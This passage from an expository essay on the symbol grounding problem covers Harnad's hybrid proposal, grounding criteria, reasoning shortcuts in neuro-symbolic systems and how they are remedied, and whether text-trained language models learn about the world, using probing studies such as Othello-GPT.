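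3. It attaches a name, "horse", to whatever passes the filter.
4. It combines names. If "horse" and "stripes" both have such filters behind them, then "zebra" can simply be "horse" plus "stripes".

Someone who had never seen a zebra could recognise one from the description "a horse with stripes", so "zebra" inherits its grounding from "horse" and "stripes". Harnad insisted only that some words must be basic, not that these two are among them.

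The neural network carries out the second step. It receives sensory copies and feedback about their names, and adjusts its weights until it picks out the features that distinguish easily confused cases. Harnad called networks a natural candidate for this work and acknowledged that there might be others. DeepProbLog's digit reader has a similar layout, but Harnad wanted the network and the symbols to be more closely connected. In his system, the features behind a name would also constrain how the system uses the name, whereas DeepProbLog's rule for addition works the same way whatever the network has learned.

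*Solving the Symbol Grounding Problem* (Taddeo and Floridi, 2005) describes a small simulation of the idea by Angelo Cangelosi, Harnad and a colleague. The network had 49 input units for a simple retina, six for words, and five hidden units. It first learned to sort pictures of circles, ellipses, squares and rectangles, and then to name them. Finally, it learned combinations of words, such as "square" with "symmetric", so that "symmetric" would become connected to pictures through "square". The researchers called learning from pictures "sensorimotor toil" and learning from words "symbolic theft", because the second gives the network a category without the work of learning it from examples.

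Critics objected to the second step because there might be no feature common to every view of every horse, and so nothing for the filter to find. Harnad replied that people had looked for such features by introspection, which was the wrong method, and that learning algorithms were too new for anyone to know what they could find. Learned image classifiers now recognise horses very well, so he was right that the images contain enough information. But the classifiers weigh many features together and don't need one that all horses share.

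### Rules that nobody can write

The engineering argument doesn't mention meaning. It starts from the difficulty of writing a rule that takes pixels to "cat", or even to "stripes".

In a strip of four pixels, where 1 is white and 0 is black, a striped patch might be (1, 0, 1, 0). If the camera moves by one pixel, the patch becomes (0, 1, 0, 1), which differs at every position. A plain grey patch is (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5). The Euclidean distance between the two striped patches is 2, but each is only 1 away from the grey one. A program that compared pixels directly would therefore group stripes with grey before grouping them with the same stripes slightly shifted.

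A programmer can fix this by adding up the differences between neighbouring pixels.

| Patch | Pixels | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Stripes | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 3 |
| Stripes, shifted | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 3 |
| Plain grey | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0 |
| Stripes twice as wide | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 1 |
| Edge of a soft shadow | 1, 0.67, 0.33, 0 | 1 |

The new rule handles the shift, but it can't distinguish wide stripes from a shadow, and it would give a picket fence the highest score. Each repair brings new exceptions, as with the penguins and the rule that birds can fly. Stripes are also easy to describe compared with cats. A small colour photograph, 224 pixels on each side, contains 150,528 numbers. A rule for picking out the photographs that show a cat would have to include cats seen from behind, hairless cats and cats half under a sofa, but exclude foxes and small dogs with pointed ears. People can tell which photographs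 show a cat, but they can't say how they do it, so they have no rule to write down.

The history of machine vision supports this argument. Shakey, a robot from the early 1970s, could obey commands such as to go to the next room and approach the big pyramid in the corner. Steels (2008) points out in *The symbol grounding problem has been solved, so what's next?* that its designers worked out themselves how a program could detect a pyramid and what would count as big, then coded the answers. By the late 1970s it was clear that such methods would have to be hugely complicated and specific to each setting. Researchers largely gave up on writing them by hand and turned to machine learning.

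Engineers kept designing features by hand for decades, such as detectors for edges and corners, and let the computer learn only how to combine them. In 2012, a neural network called AlexNet, which also learned the features themselves, entered the ImageNet contest for naming the main object in a photograph. Given five guesses from a list of 1,000 categories, it missed 15.3% of the time. The runner-up, which used hand-designed features, missed 26.2% of the time. Almost everyone in the field switched to learned features over the next few years.

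That is strong evidence, but only about how to find the rule. A trained network is itself a procedure for getting from pixels to "cat", and a person could in principle enter AlexNet's 60 million weights by hand. The hard part was working out what those weights should be. The argument also doesn't apply to categories with simple boundaries. Engineers can easily write a program that reads barcodes, because barcodes were designed for programs to read.

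### Three claims about grounding

"Symbols need grounding" can mean at least three things:

- Contact: a system's symbols have meaning only if the system has causal contact with the world.
- Format: they have meaning only if non-symbolic representations, such as images, connect them to the world.
- Learning: the system has to learn those representations.

Harnad's proposal includes all three, which may be why people tend to accept or reject them together. The arguments so far support some of them much more strongly than others.

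| Argument | Contact | Format | Learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese room | No; Searle thought that even contact would not be enough | No | No |
| Harnad's dictionary | Yes, for some symbols | Supports a non-symbolic link of some kind | No |
| Unwritable rules | No | In practice, for irregular categories | In practice, for irregular categories |

A thermostat has causal contact with the world. The temperature of the room bends a strip of metal, which closes a switch, so the switch's position depends on the temperature. Yet Searle seems right that we speak only metaphorically when we say a thermostat "perceives" the cold. Causal contact is therefore not sufficient for meaning, at least not for the kind that words have. A thermostat has no way to combine its single state with others, as "horse" combines with "stripes".

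This doesn't refute the claim that contact is necessary. Words such as "seven" pose a bigger problem for it, since numbers don't cause anything. Steels accepts that words like "serendipity" will never have a perceptual test. The claim can still hold for the system as a whole, with some words in contact with things and the rest depending on those words.

Externalist theories of reference suggest that the contact can also be very indirect. On these theories, what a word refers to depends partly on facts outside the speaker's head, such as the history of the word's use. The philosopher Hilary Putnam said he couldn't tell an elm from a beech, but his word "elm" still referred to elms because other people in his community could tell the two apart. If that is right, a speaker can refer to elms without any inner elm detector, learned or not. This would count against the format and learning claims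 as claims about reference.

Harnad accepted a similar point about gold. People might first have picked out gold by its yellow shine and later discovered that fool's gold shines too, but "gold" would have referred to the real metal all along. But he objected to the suggestion that symbols only need connecting to the world "in the right way", because finding the right way is most of the problem. Both sides have a point, since they are explaining different things. Externalism explains what "elm" refers to, but not how a robot sent to fetch elm logs could identify them.

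A hand-calibrated sensor is a useful test of the format claim. *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (Brooks, 1990) describes Tom and Jerry, two toy cars that Rodney Brooks and his group at MIT turned into robots. Each had four infrared sensors that gave a one-bit signal, and the builders tuned each sensor to switch at a particular distance. The robot's program received a 1 or a 0 for "something is near", with no image or other analogue copy to filter. Infrared light and a threshold linked that bit to the nearby object. So a discrete state can depend reliably on the world through a physical process that isn't a representation. The dictionary argument requires that the chain of definitions end in something other than another definition, and a tuned sensor meets that requirement.

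The same sensor counts against the learning claim, and so does an evolved reflex. A frog snaps at small, dark, moving things without having to learn to. Evolution arguably did the learning for the frog, but not for Tom and Jerry's sensors. Harnad allowed that some categorical representations are innate. He thought most are learned because evolution could hardly have anticipated all the categories people use, such as bicycles. His argument and the engineering one both depend on the number of categories. Evolution or engineers can build in a few, but an advanced system needs far too many for that, and nobody knows how to describe the boundaries of most of them.

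A frog that snaps at flies will also snap at a small pellet, so it is unclear whether its inner signal stands for flies or for anything small and moving. Learned symbols can be ambiguous in the same way.

### Who is allowed to supply the meaning?

Taddeo and Floridi hold proposed solutions to a much stricter standard, which they call the zero semantical commitment condition. Under this condition, a machine solves the grounding problem only if it works out the meanings of its symbols by itself. Its designers may give it sensors, memory and learning algorithms, but they may not build in any meanings, and nobody may supply them later.

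Taddeo and Floridi apply this condition to an imaginary robot, PERC, which has a camera and Harnad's hybrid design. PERC is supposed to form categories such as "quadruped animal". If it learns from labelled pictures, the person who chose the labels has supplied the category. If it learns without labels, its designers still have to build in biases about what to look for, and someone has to check whether the groups it finds make sense. All eight proposals they reviewed failed. CLARION, which learns by reinforcement, failed partly because a programmer had decided what counted as success. Almost every AI system in use today also fails by that standard.

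People would also fail the condition, since infants inherit perceptual biases and learn words from adults. Taddeo and Floridi think it is fair to take both for granted in people but not in machines, because the problem is to explain how meaning could arise where there was none. That is a real question, but it is different from whether a particular system's word "horse" is about horses. A child who learned the word from a parent does mean horses by it, and it is hard to see why learning from a labelled photograph should stop a machine from doing the same. Müller's *Which symbol grounding problem should we try to solve?* (2015) argues that nothing can meet Taddeo and Floridi's condition, including the solution they later proposed.

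Steels agreed that supervised learning leaves the meaning in human hands, but thought that he had found a way around it. In his experiments, robots invent their own words by playing a guessing game about colours:

1. Two robots look at the same set of colour samples. One of them, the speaker, secretly picks a sample.
2. The speaker looks for a colour category that fits its sample and none of the others. If it has no such category, it creates one.
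3. It says its word for the category, or makes one up from random syllables, such as "wabado".
4. The hearer points to the sample it thinks the word applies to, and the speaker indicates whether that is right.
5. After a success, both raise the score of the word they used and lower the scores of its rivals. After a failure, the word's score falls.

The robots began without any words or colour categories. In a population of 20 agents, a shared vocabulary emerged, and the agents came to succeed almost every time. Their colour categories also became more alike. Agents that only had to tell colours apart, and never talked about them, also succeeded, but their categories varied much more between agents.

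Steels concluded that the symbol grounding problem had been solved. The experiment shows that a group can agree on words for things around it without being given the words or the categories. But people chose the game, made colour the only relevant feature, and wrote the scoring rule, so a strict reader of the zero-commitment condition could still object. A more practical limitation is that words like "wabado" label things that both robots can see. Cangelosi responded in *Solutions and Open Challenges for the Symbol Grounding Problem* that the step from such labels to relations between symbols, which produces words like "zebra", needs the most research.

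Müller suggests reconsidering the role of a system's goals. In the guessing game, a distinction between two blues matters only because a robot needs it to win. A programmer gave the robots that goal, and it is at least as hard to say what a machine would need to have its own goals as it is to answer the question about symbols.

### Doing without central symbols

Brooks proposed to avoid the problem. His physical grounding hypothesis is that an intelligent system must have its representations grounded in the physical world. He reported that once his group committed to this, the need for traditional symbols soon faded. He argued that "the world is its own best model" because it is always up to date and contains every detail, so a robot only has to sense it often enough.

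His robot Herbert wandered around offices and took empty drink cans from people's desks. It had no central description of the room, and its modules did not send each other messages. A laser system found can-shaped objects and drove the robot until it was in front of one. The arm's controller detected only that the wheels had stopped turning, which triggered the arm to start searching. The hand closed when something broke an infrared beam between its fingers. Herbert would also take a can that a person placed in its hand, because it was not following a plan that this could disrupt.

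Herbert did not learn its behavior. People designed each of its modules by hand as a small finite-state machine, so the robot is further evidence that a system can be in close contact with the world without learning or neural networks.

Brooks also argued from evolution. Life took billions of years to produce animals that could move about and sense their surroundings well, and writing and expert knowledge came only in the last few thousand. He inferred that language and reasoning must be fairly simple once perception and movement are in place. Recent AI partly supports this. Physical skill does seem to be harder for machines, since the vision-language-action model at Tufts struggled with three blocks at a time when other models were solving olympiad problems. But the models that reason well didn't acquire physical skill first, and learned instead from the writing of people who had it.

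Taddeo and Floridi object that Brooks only postpones the grounding problem, which comes back as soon as a robot needs language. Brooks rejected traditional AI's representation schemes and explicit representations of goals, but he accepted that a robot could have partial models of the world. Critics often said that he ruled out every kind of representation, and *Intelligence without Representation* quotes his later reply that this criticism was invalid. Steels built his robots' basic movements in Brooks's style and put words and categories on top. He thought the choice between symbolic and non-symbolic representations was a false one, which seems right for robots that work with people. Herbert could take a can from a cluttered desk without a symbol for "can", but it had nothing that an instruction such as "leave the red ones" could connect to.

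## Do the symbols a hybrid system learns mean what its designers intended?

Herbert would have needed a symbol for "red" to follow that instruction, and a neural network could have learned one from examples. But a learned symbol may not stand for what its name suggests. Hybrid systems trained only on final answers are prone to reasoning shortcuts, in which they satisfy their rules and answer correctly using symbols with unintended meanings.

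### Six ways to read three digits

Suppose a digit-adding system is trained on only two kinds of example: an image of a 2 and an image of a 3, labeled 5, and an image of a 2 and an image of a 4, labeled 6. The same network reads each image separately. If it reads the 2 as *a*, it must read the 3 as 5 − *a* and the 4 as 6 − *a* to match the labels, so any whole number *a* from 0 to 5 fits the training data.

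| Reads 2 as | Reads 3 as | Reads 4 as | Sums of the two pairs | Products of the two pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 6 | 5 and 6 | 0 and 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 5 | 5 and 6 | 4 and 5 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 and 6 | 6 and 8 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 5 and 6 | 6 and 9 |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | 5 and 6 | 4 and 8 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 5 and 6 | 0 and 5 |

All six rows fit the labels perfectly, so the training loss doesn't favour the correct one, where a is 2. Even a million more images of the same two pairs wouldn't help, but adding examples of 2 + 2 = 4 would, because that sum is possible only if a is 2. As *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (2026) points out, a network that has learned a wrong reading is already at an optimum, so ordinary gradient training won't correct it.

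*Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) gives a general way to count these shortcuts. Let g be the true symbols in an input, α(g) the symbols the network reports, and β the rules that turn symbols into answers. A reading α fits the training data if β(α(g)) = β(g) for every g that occurs there. The shortcuts are all the readings that fit except the intended one, so the example has five.

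Marra and colleagues describe a more extreme case. A system receives three images of digits and only one rule, that the first two digits must add up to the third. It can satisfy this rule by labeling every image as 0.

### Pedestrians and red lights

*Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) analyses in detail the standard example of a harmful shortcut, a self-driving car. The car's network detects red lights and pedestrians separately, and a rule makes the car stop if either is present. If the network labels every pedestrian as a red light, the car will still stop whenever it should.

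Three combinations of the two symbols mean "stop": a red light, a pedestrian, or both. For each of these scenes, the network can output any of the three combinations and the car will still stop. So 3³ = 27 readings fit the training data, even if the data cover every possible scene, and 26 of them are wrong. If stop signs are a third reason to stop, seven combinations mean "stop" and the number of readings that fit rises to 7⁷, or 823,543.

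The confusion may be harmless in a car that only ever uses this rule, apart from the false explanation that the car stopped for a red light. It becomes dangerous if someone reuses the network in an ambulance, which may cross red lights in an emergency but must still stop for pedestrians. The network would classify a pedestrian as a red light, so the ambulance would not stop.

Shortcuts can also arise in reinforcement learning. In one simulated task, an agent has to reach a pickaxe and a gem, in either order, before going to a door. The agent can swap the symbols for the two objects without losing any reward, and the mistake matters only when a later task requires just one of them.

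The car's "red light" symbol is causally connected to the world through a camera, and a network learned the connection from data, but the symbol still picks out the wrong things. Learning connects symbols to inputs, but it doesn't by itself ensure that the connection is the one the designers intended. Harnad's proposal is less vulnerable to this problem because his network receives feedback on the names themselves. Systems that learn from final answers don't get that feedback, but their labels are easier to collect.

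### When do the rules settle the meaning?

Symbols are identifiable if only one reading fits the rules and the training data. According to Marconato and colleagues, the number of readings that fit depends on the rules, the combinations in the training data, the loss function and the network's architecture. If only the intended reading fits, any DeepProbLog system that predicts the answers perfectly must also have learned the intended symbols. This result assumes that each input has one true set of symbols and that each set has one right answer.

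When the same network reads each input separately, a simple test for a rule that combines several inputs is whether putting the same symbol in every place gives a different answer for each symbol. Addition passes, because 0 + 0, 1 + 1, 2 + 2 and so on all have different sums. The rule "say whether two bits differ" fails, because the answer is "no" for both two 0s and two 1s. A network could read every 0 as a 1 and every 1 as a 0 and still always give the right answer.

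If a rule passes this test and the training data pair the symbols at random, low answer error guarantees low symbol error. The guarantee is loose, though, since for two images the bound on the symbol error is proportional to the square root of the answer error. Reducing the answer error a hundredfold therefore reduces the bound only tenfold.

Checking an arbitrary set of rules for shortcuts is much harder. In *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026) prove that deciding whether a task is free of shortcuts is coNP-complete, which means that no known method is fast on every task. They also show that a quick check, swapping two symbols to see whether the rules still hold, can miss shortcuts. Suppose that a system learns the colours of a traffic light only from the rule that green comes before amber, amber before red, and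 red before green. Swapping any two colours breaks the rule, so the check finds no shortcut, but the system could still satisfy the rule while mistaking green for amber, amber for red, and red for green.

Shifts like this are symmetries of the rules. *Reasoning Shortcuts and Value Symmetries* (2026) treats shortcuts that differ only by a symmetry as one failure, so training and testing need to deal with only one of them. Symmetries don't explain every shortcut. A car that reports both pedestrians and red lights as "red light" has merged two symbols, and relabelling can't separate them.

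Small tasks can be checked before anyone trains a network. *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2024) provides a program that counts the ways a system could interpret the inputs and still match the training labels. For three bits and the rule "all three are 1", the count is 6, the number of ways to reorder the bits. For the rule "an odd number of them are 1", it is 24, because a system can also flip any two bits. Both counts assume training data with all eight combinations. With only one training example, the second count rises to 192.

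### How often do trained systems take shortcuts?

To test whether systems learn the shortcuts available to them, Marconato and colleagues trained 30 copies each of DeepProbLog, a network with semantic loss and a Logic Tensor Network to near-perfect performance on digit addition. The training data included all 100 pairs of digits. When one network read both images together, 97% of the DeepProbLog copies, 83% of the semantic-loss copies and all of the Logic Tensor Network copies learned a shortcut. For example, such a network can report the digits in the wrong order, because the sum stays the same. When the network had to read each image separately, none of the copies learned a shortcut.

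Reading each digit separately is not enough if the training data leave out too many combinations. In another version of the task, the systems saw only 16 pairs, with both digits even or both odd. A system can then confuse even digits with odd ones, because 4 + 8 and 3 + 9 have the same sum. Bortolotti and colleagues tested several systems on this task and on simulated driving scenes. The table gives F1 scores, which combine precision and recall; a perfect score is 100.

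| | DeepProbLog | Logic Tensor Network | Concept bottleneck model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even and odd digits: sums | 94 | 66 | 89 |
| Even and odd digits: symbols | 6 | 5 | 44 |
| Driving: actions | 80 | 82 | 60 |
| Driving: symbols | 49 | 46 | 61 |
| Driving: actions under the ambulance rule | 62 | 72 | 45 |

DeepProbLog scored 6 on the digits, below the 10 or so expected from random guessing, so it must have been misreading them systematically. Its score on the driving actions fell by 18 points when the researchers switched to the ambulance rule.

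These benchmarks contain shortcuts by design, so they can't show how common shortcuts are elsewhere. The best evidence from real data comes from Marconato and colleagues, who tested DeepProbLog on dashcam images with 21 symbols. DeepProbLog scored 71.4 on the actions and 39.4 on the symbols. Ordinary recognition errors may explain some of that gap, since a network trained directly on symbol labels scored only 60.3 on the symbols.

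### Learning the rules as well

The third system in the table, a concept bottleneck model, predicts human-named concepts, such as "pedestrian", and then calculates its answer from those concepts alone. Its designers usually label the concepts in at least some of the training data. For the digit task, Bortolotti and colleagues supplied labels for 100 examples, covering only the digits 3, 4, 8 and 9. These partial labels help explain why its symbol score was much higher than the others' but still only 44.

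A concept bottleneck model also learns the rule that connects its concepts to the answer, which creates more ways to go wrong. Suppose the task is to say whether the sum of two digits is odd, and the training data include no even digit followed by an odd one. The model could report every odd digit as 1 and every even digit as 0, then subtract the second number from the first. It would get every training example right but would answer −1 for an even digit followed by an odd one.

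Researchers call such a combination of wrong concepts or wrong rules a joint reasoning shortcut. These can far outnumber ordinary shortcuts and are harder to remove. Concept labels can make the concepts accurate without ensuring that the model learns the right rule.

### What each remedy rules out

The most direct remedy is to label the symbols. In the example with three digits, labelling a single image of a 3 rules out all five shortcuts, because it fixes the value of *a*. Takemura and colleagues show that a few well-chosen labels are sometimes enough, but that in the worst case a person has to label every ambiguous symbol. A network that reads a whole scene at once may learn the labelled combinations correctly and still misread the rest, so a complete guarantee could require labels for every combination.

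Some systems need less labelling because they use a few labelled images as prototypes and classify each new image by the prototype it most resembles. This works well for digits, which look distinct. On the dashcam images, neither prototypes nor ordinary symbol labels have removed all the shortcuts. Labels raised DeepProbLog's score for symbols from 39.4 to 60.5 but lowered its score for actions from 71.4 to 68.2.

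A second task can do the same job as labels. If the digit system also has to predict products, the correct answers are 6 and 8, and only one row of the table gives both. Marconato and colleagues trained DeepProbLog on a similar task with very few pairs of digits. Its score for symbols was 0 with sums alone, 37.6 with products alone and 99.8 with both. The choice of task matters, because asking which digit in each pair is larger would leave three of the six readings. The extra task also needs its own labels, and nobody has a general method for finding a task that removes every shortcut.

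Other remedies need no extra labels. An entropy term in the loss rewards the network for using all its symbols about equally often. A reconstruction term requires the network to rebuild each image from its symbols and some information about style, which is hard if two digits share a symbol. In the three-digit example, the reconstruction term would exclude only the reading in which 2 and 4 both become 3, leaving four shortcuts. The next table shows how these remedies affected the symbol scores on the task with even and odd digits.

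| Added to training | DeepProbLog | Semantic loss | Logic Tensor Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Reconstruction | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Entropy | 0.1 | 0.1 | 53.9 |
| Symbol labels | 0.1 | 21.5 | 0.2 |
| Entropy and symbol labels | 88.0 | 41.5 | 98.6 |
| All three | 96.2 | 47.2 | 98.5 |

No single remedy was enough, but combining the entropy term with labels worked well for two of the three systems. On the dashcam images, the entropy term alone raised the score for symbols by about nine points without lowering the score for actions. It is therefore worth trying, although no one has proved that it reduces the number of shortcuts.

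Pretrained vision-language models, which learn from huge numbers of images paired with text, could supply symbol labels cheaply. A model that can match photographs with captions has probably already learned to distinguish pedestrians from traffic lights. Marconato and colleagues are cautious because studies from 2025 found that such models misidentified some basic visual concepts. Current models are much better, so those studies provide little evidence of how well one would label ordinary street scenes today. Mislabelling is a greater risk for specialised concepts that rarely appear in captions. A hybrid system trained on the labels would learn any consistent mistakes, so people would still need to check a sample.

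People can also correct a system's symbols while it is in use. This requires feedback on the symbols themselves, because someone who rates only the car's driving would approve of stops made for the wrong reason. Knowing which symbols to check also helps, but ordinary hybrid systems tend to assign high confidence even to wrong symbols. A method called bears trains five to ten networks and pushes them toward different solutions. If the networks give the same answers about green lights but different answers about pedestrians and red lights, a person can label examples of the last two. This requires fewer labels than choosing examples by a single network's uncertainty, but several times as much training.

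*A homotopy-type-theoretic generalization of neurosymbolic inference* (2026) describes the ideal as equal confidence in all readings that fit the data equally well. In the example with three digits, the system would give each of the six rows a probability of one sixth. It would still get every sum right, but anyone who wanted to reuse its digits would know not to rely on them.

Language models can now help to write the rules. Bortolotti, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-Formalizing Neuro-Symbolic Predictors*, found that the better models often turn written descriptions into formulas similar to those human experts write. But the researchers gave the models a complete list of symbols and their meanings, because they wanted to test rule-writing separately from identifying symbols. A language model can therefore write a correct rule about pedestrians even if the network that uses the rule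 mislabels pedestrians as red lights.

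## How much of the world can a system learn from text alone?

A language model can write correct rules about pedestrians because it has learned from a huge amount of text about them. The first large language models learned only from text, yet they could answer questions about streets, animals and weather without being able to detect any of them. Researchers disagree about whether such a model has learned about the world or only about how people write. Leading models now train on images too, so most of the evidence about text alone comes from models several years old.

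### The octopus argument

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, argued that a system trained only on the form of language cannot learn its meaning. They defined form as anything observable about language, such as marks on a page or bytes in a file, and meaning as the relation between an expression and what a speaker intends to communicate by it. That intent concerns something outside language. For example, the intent behind "Open the window!" involves an actual window.

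"Climbing towards NLU: On Meaning, Form, and Understanding in the Age of Data" (2020) describes a thought experiment in which two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and talk by telegraph through an underwater cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable. It knows no English, but it gets good at predicting B's replies, and one day it cuts the cable and starts answering A in B's place.

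The octopus handles small talk well. When A describes a coconut catapult she has invented, it sends "Cool idea, great job!", because B used to reply that way to similar messages. Then a bear attacks A, who has only some sticks and asks how to make a weapon. The octopus has nothing useful to say, because it has never seen a stick or a bear, and it couldn't pick out a coconut from a row of objects.

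The story combines a prediction about behaviour with a claim about meaning, and the prediction has not held up well. When Bender and Koller typed the story's bear emergency into GPT-2, a 2019 language model, it produced "You're not going to get away with this!" Any current assistant would give sensible advice. Current assistants aren't strict counterexamples, because the argument covers only systems trained to predict text, and assistants also learn from images and people's ratings. But Bender and Koller also held that the amount of text was irrelevant, and most of the information an assistant can give about bears almost certainly comes from predicting text.

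Two further thought experiments deal more directly with meaning. In one, a model trains on all the Java code on GitHub, without seeing any program run, and then has to predict a program's output. In the other, a model trains on English text and, separately, on a large collection of uncaptioned photographs, and then has to say how many dogs in a picture are jumping. Bender and Koller thought both tasks impossible because the training data lack the necessary information.

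They conceded that a learner able to interpret the unit tests in GitHub code might learn some of what Java means, because those tests state what a program should output for a given input. They also conceded that if a model learned to translate as accurately from separate texts in two languages as from matched translations, this would seem to contradict their conclusion, unless accurate translation doesn't require understanding.

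### Five kinds of grounding

The main objection to the octopus argument is that the form of a text depends on the world. In *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, Ramidi and Scharp (2026) quote the computer scientist Anders Søgaard, who points out that someone describing a hike is likely to use words like "mountain", "trail" and "camping". These words occur together because the things they refer to are found together. Word order carries information too, as in "Veni, vidi, vici", which lists Caesar's actions in the order he performed them.

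A causal link isn't enough for meaning, though, as the thermostat shows. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, try to say what else is required. Their title adapts Harnad's symbol grounding problem to language models, which compute with vectors. They distinguish five things that people call grounding, here applied to a representation of dogs:

- **Referential grounding** connects it to actual dogs.
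- **Sensorimotor grounding** connects it to sensory or motor representations, such as a mental image of a dog.
- **Relational grounding** connects it to other words, such as "pet" and "furry".
- **Communicative grounding** is the process by which two speakers make sure they are using "dog" in the same way.
- **Epistemic grounding** connects it to stored information, such as a database of facts about dogs.

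Only referential grounding connects representations to the world. The other kinds connect representations to each other or rely on people whose words already have meaning. Harnad's solution included mental images, but even a mental image of a dog leaves open what makes it about dogs. In *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, Cojocariu (2026) agrees that only referential grounding connects directly with things, but maintains that the vector grounding problem remains unsolved.

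Coelho Mollo and Millière base their own solution on two conditions from mainstream theories of mental representation. An internal state must carry information about something in the world, and a selection process must have given it the function of carrying that information. For example, some neurons in the visual cortex respond to edges, and evolution kept them because information about edges is useful. Because they have this function, they can fail at it, as when an optical illusion makes them respond to an edge that isn't there. A tree ring carries information about past rainfall but has no such function, so it can't misrepresent the rainfall.

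Language models meet the first condition indirectly, through the people who wrote the text. Coelho Mollo and Millière compare this to how people who have never been near enriched uranium can still talk about it because they have learned about it from others. Putnam similarly argued that he could refer to elms, even though he couldn't tell them from beeches, because other people could.

The second condition is harder to meet, because a model that learns to predict the next word seems to acquire a function that concerns only words. Their main argument here is about fine-tuning. Suppose judges choose the more accurate of two answers, and training makes the chosen answers more likely. This training preserves internal states because they help the answers match the facts, so the success of those states depends on the world and not just on text.

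The weak point is that judges can be wrong. If a judge believes that Sydney is the capital of Australia, training will reward "Sydney". The surviving states may then have the function of tracking what judges believe, which usually but not always matches the facts. Training against proof checkers and software tests largely avoids this problem, but it only covers proofs and programs and leaves out subjects such as dogs and uranium.

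Coelho Mollo and Millière claim only that some of a language model's internal states and outputs can be about things in the world without a person interpreting them. They do not claim that language models understand anything or have minds.

### Looking for the world inside models

Fluent answers can't settle how much of the world a system has learned from text. In *Evaluating Large Language Models on the Frame and Symbol Grounding Problems*, Oka (2025) asked 13 models about a "kluben", an invented object that is warm, soft and elastic and absorbs light, and scored their answers on qualities such as coherence, creativity and style. Several commercial models did consistently well. But klubens don't exist, so the test measures how well a model can elaborate on a description and gives little evidence about whether its words refer to things in the world.

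Other researchers have studied the models with probes, which are small models trained to predict some fact, such as a city's latitude, from a larger model's internal vectors.

The best-known experiment uses Othello, a board game in which players capture each other's discs by turning them over. In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, on lists of moves from 20 million randomly generated games. Each move was the name of a square, and the model never received the rules or a picture of a board. It learned to predict legal moves with an error rate of 0.01%.

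Li and colleagues then used probes to classify each square as empty, black or white. The best probes were wrong about 1.7% of the time, compared with about 26% for probes on an untrained network. To find out whether the model used this information, the researchers edited its vectors so that the probe would classify one disc as having changed colour. The model's predictions changed to suit the altered board, with an average of 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 without the edit. The edits also worked for boards that no legal game could produce.

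The probes in that experiment were small nonlinear networks. Simpler linear probes got about a fifth of the squares wrong, which suggested that the model stored the board in a complicated way. Neel Nanda and colleagues later found that linear probes worked almost perfectly when trained to classify pieces as "mine" or "theirs" instead of black or white. The model represented the board from the point of view of the player about to move, so the earlier linear probes had been trained on the wrong categories.

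Other early experiments studied colours and directions. In 2021 Mostafa Abdou and colleagues compared the vectors for colour words in text-trained models with a standard map that places colours by how similar they look to people. The two arrangements matched better than chance, and more closely for warm colours than for cool ones.

Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick (2022) tested whether GPT-3 could connect direction words to a simple world. They gave it a few examples of grids of digits, each with a single 1 marking a position, paired with the right word for that position. The largest version could often apply direction words that were missing from the examples. It could also do this when the researchers rotated all the directions together, but not when they assigned the words at random. A few examples were enough for the model to map its existing arrangement of direction words onto the grid.

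In 2023 Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark looked for representations of place and time in Llama 2, Meta's family of language models. They trained linear probes to predict the latitude and longitude of nearly 40,000 places from the model's vectors for their names. For the largest model, the probes explained about 91% of the variation in location across the world, but only about 36% within New York City. Probes for the death dates of historical figures explained more than 80% of the variation.

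These results are easy to overstate. A probe that placed every town at the centre of its country would score well on a world map and terribly within a single city, which is roughly the pattern Gurnee and Tegmark found. When they left a country out of the probe's training, the probe did worse on places there. Much simpler methods can also extract a rough map from text. In 2009 Max Louwerse and Rolf Zwaan estimated the positions of American cities just from how their names were distributed in written English.

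A probe, like the decoder that McCoy and colleagues trained, can show only that information is present, while edits such as those in Othello-GPT can show that the model uses it. Even then, the model may lack a coherent picture of the whole. In 2024 Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions for taxi journeys in Manhattan. The models nearly always proposed legal turns, and probes could usually recover the taxi's location. But the street map that the researchers reconstructed from one model's directions contained streets that don't exist. Forcing a detour at about 1% of turns made roughly a third of the journeys fail.

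Othello is also an unusually favourable case, because a list of moves completely determines the board, whereas a novel can mention a dog without specifying what it looks like. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept this in a blog post about the published version of their paper, saying that text prediction alone is most likely to produce grounded states in formally constrained domains like board games.

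### Comparisons with people

If text leaves out much of what people learn by seeing and touching, a text-trained model should be worst at the features of words that depend most on the senses. In 2025 Qihui Xu and colleagues tested this with 4,442 words that people had already rated. Some ratings, such as how pleasant a word is, had little to do with the senses. Others recorded how strongly people experience what a word refers to through a sense such as sight or smell, or by acting on it with a body part such as the hand or foot.

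Xu and colleagues asked four language models for the same ratings. The models agreed most with people on features that were neither sensory nor motor, less on sensory features and least on motor ones. GPT-4 and Gemini, which had also been trained on images, were closer to people on features related to vision than the two text-only models were.

The order of these results supports the idea that text carries less information about the body than about feelings and abstract matters. The effect of images is less certain, because GPT-4 was also more capable than the text-only GPT-3.5. All four models are now old, and newer ones may rate the words much better.

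*A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (Floridi, Jia and Tohmé, 2025) cites a 2024 comparison of people with models that use images. The models were sensitive to some features of pictures but still did not match people on affordances, the actions an object makes possible.

Text-trained models have done better when asked to compare things. Ramidi and Scharp describe a study in which people and two AI models chose the odd one out from groups of objects, making 4.7 million judgements about 1,854 objects in all. One of the models, ChatGPT-3.5, learned from text. The researchers worked out which features would explain each set of choices. The models' features were similar to the human ones, and many, such as being related to animals, were easy to interpret.

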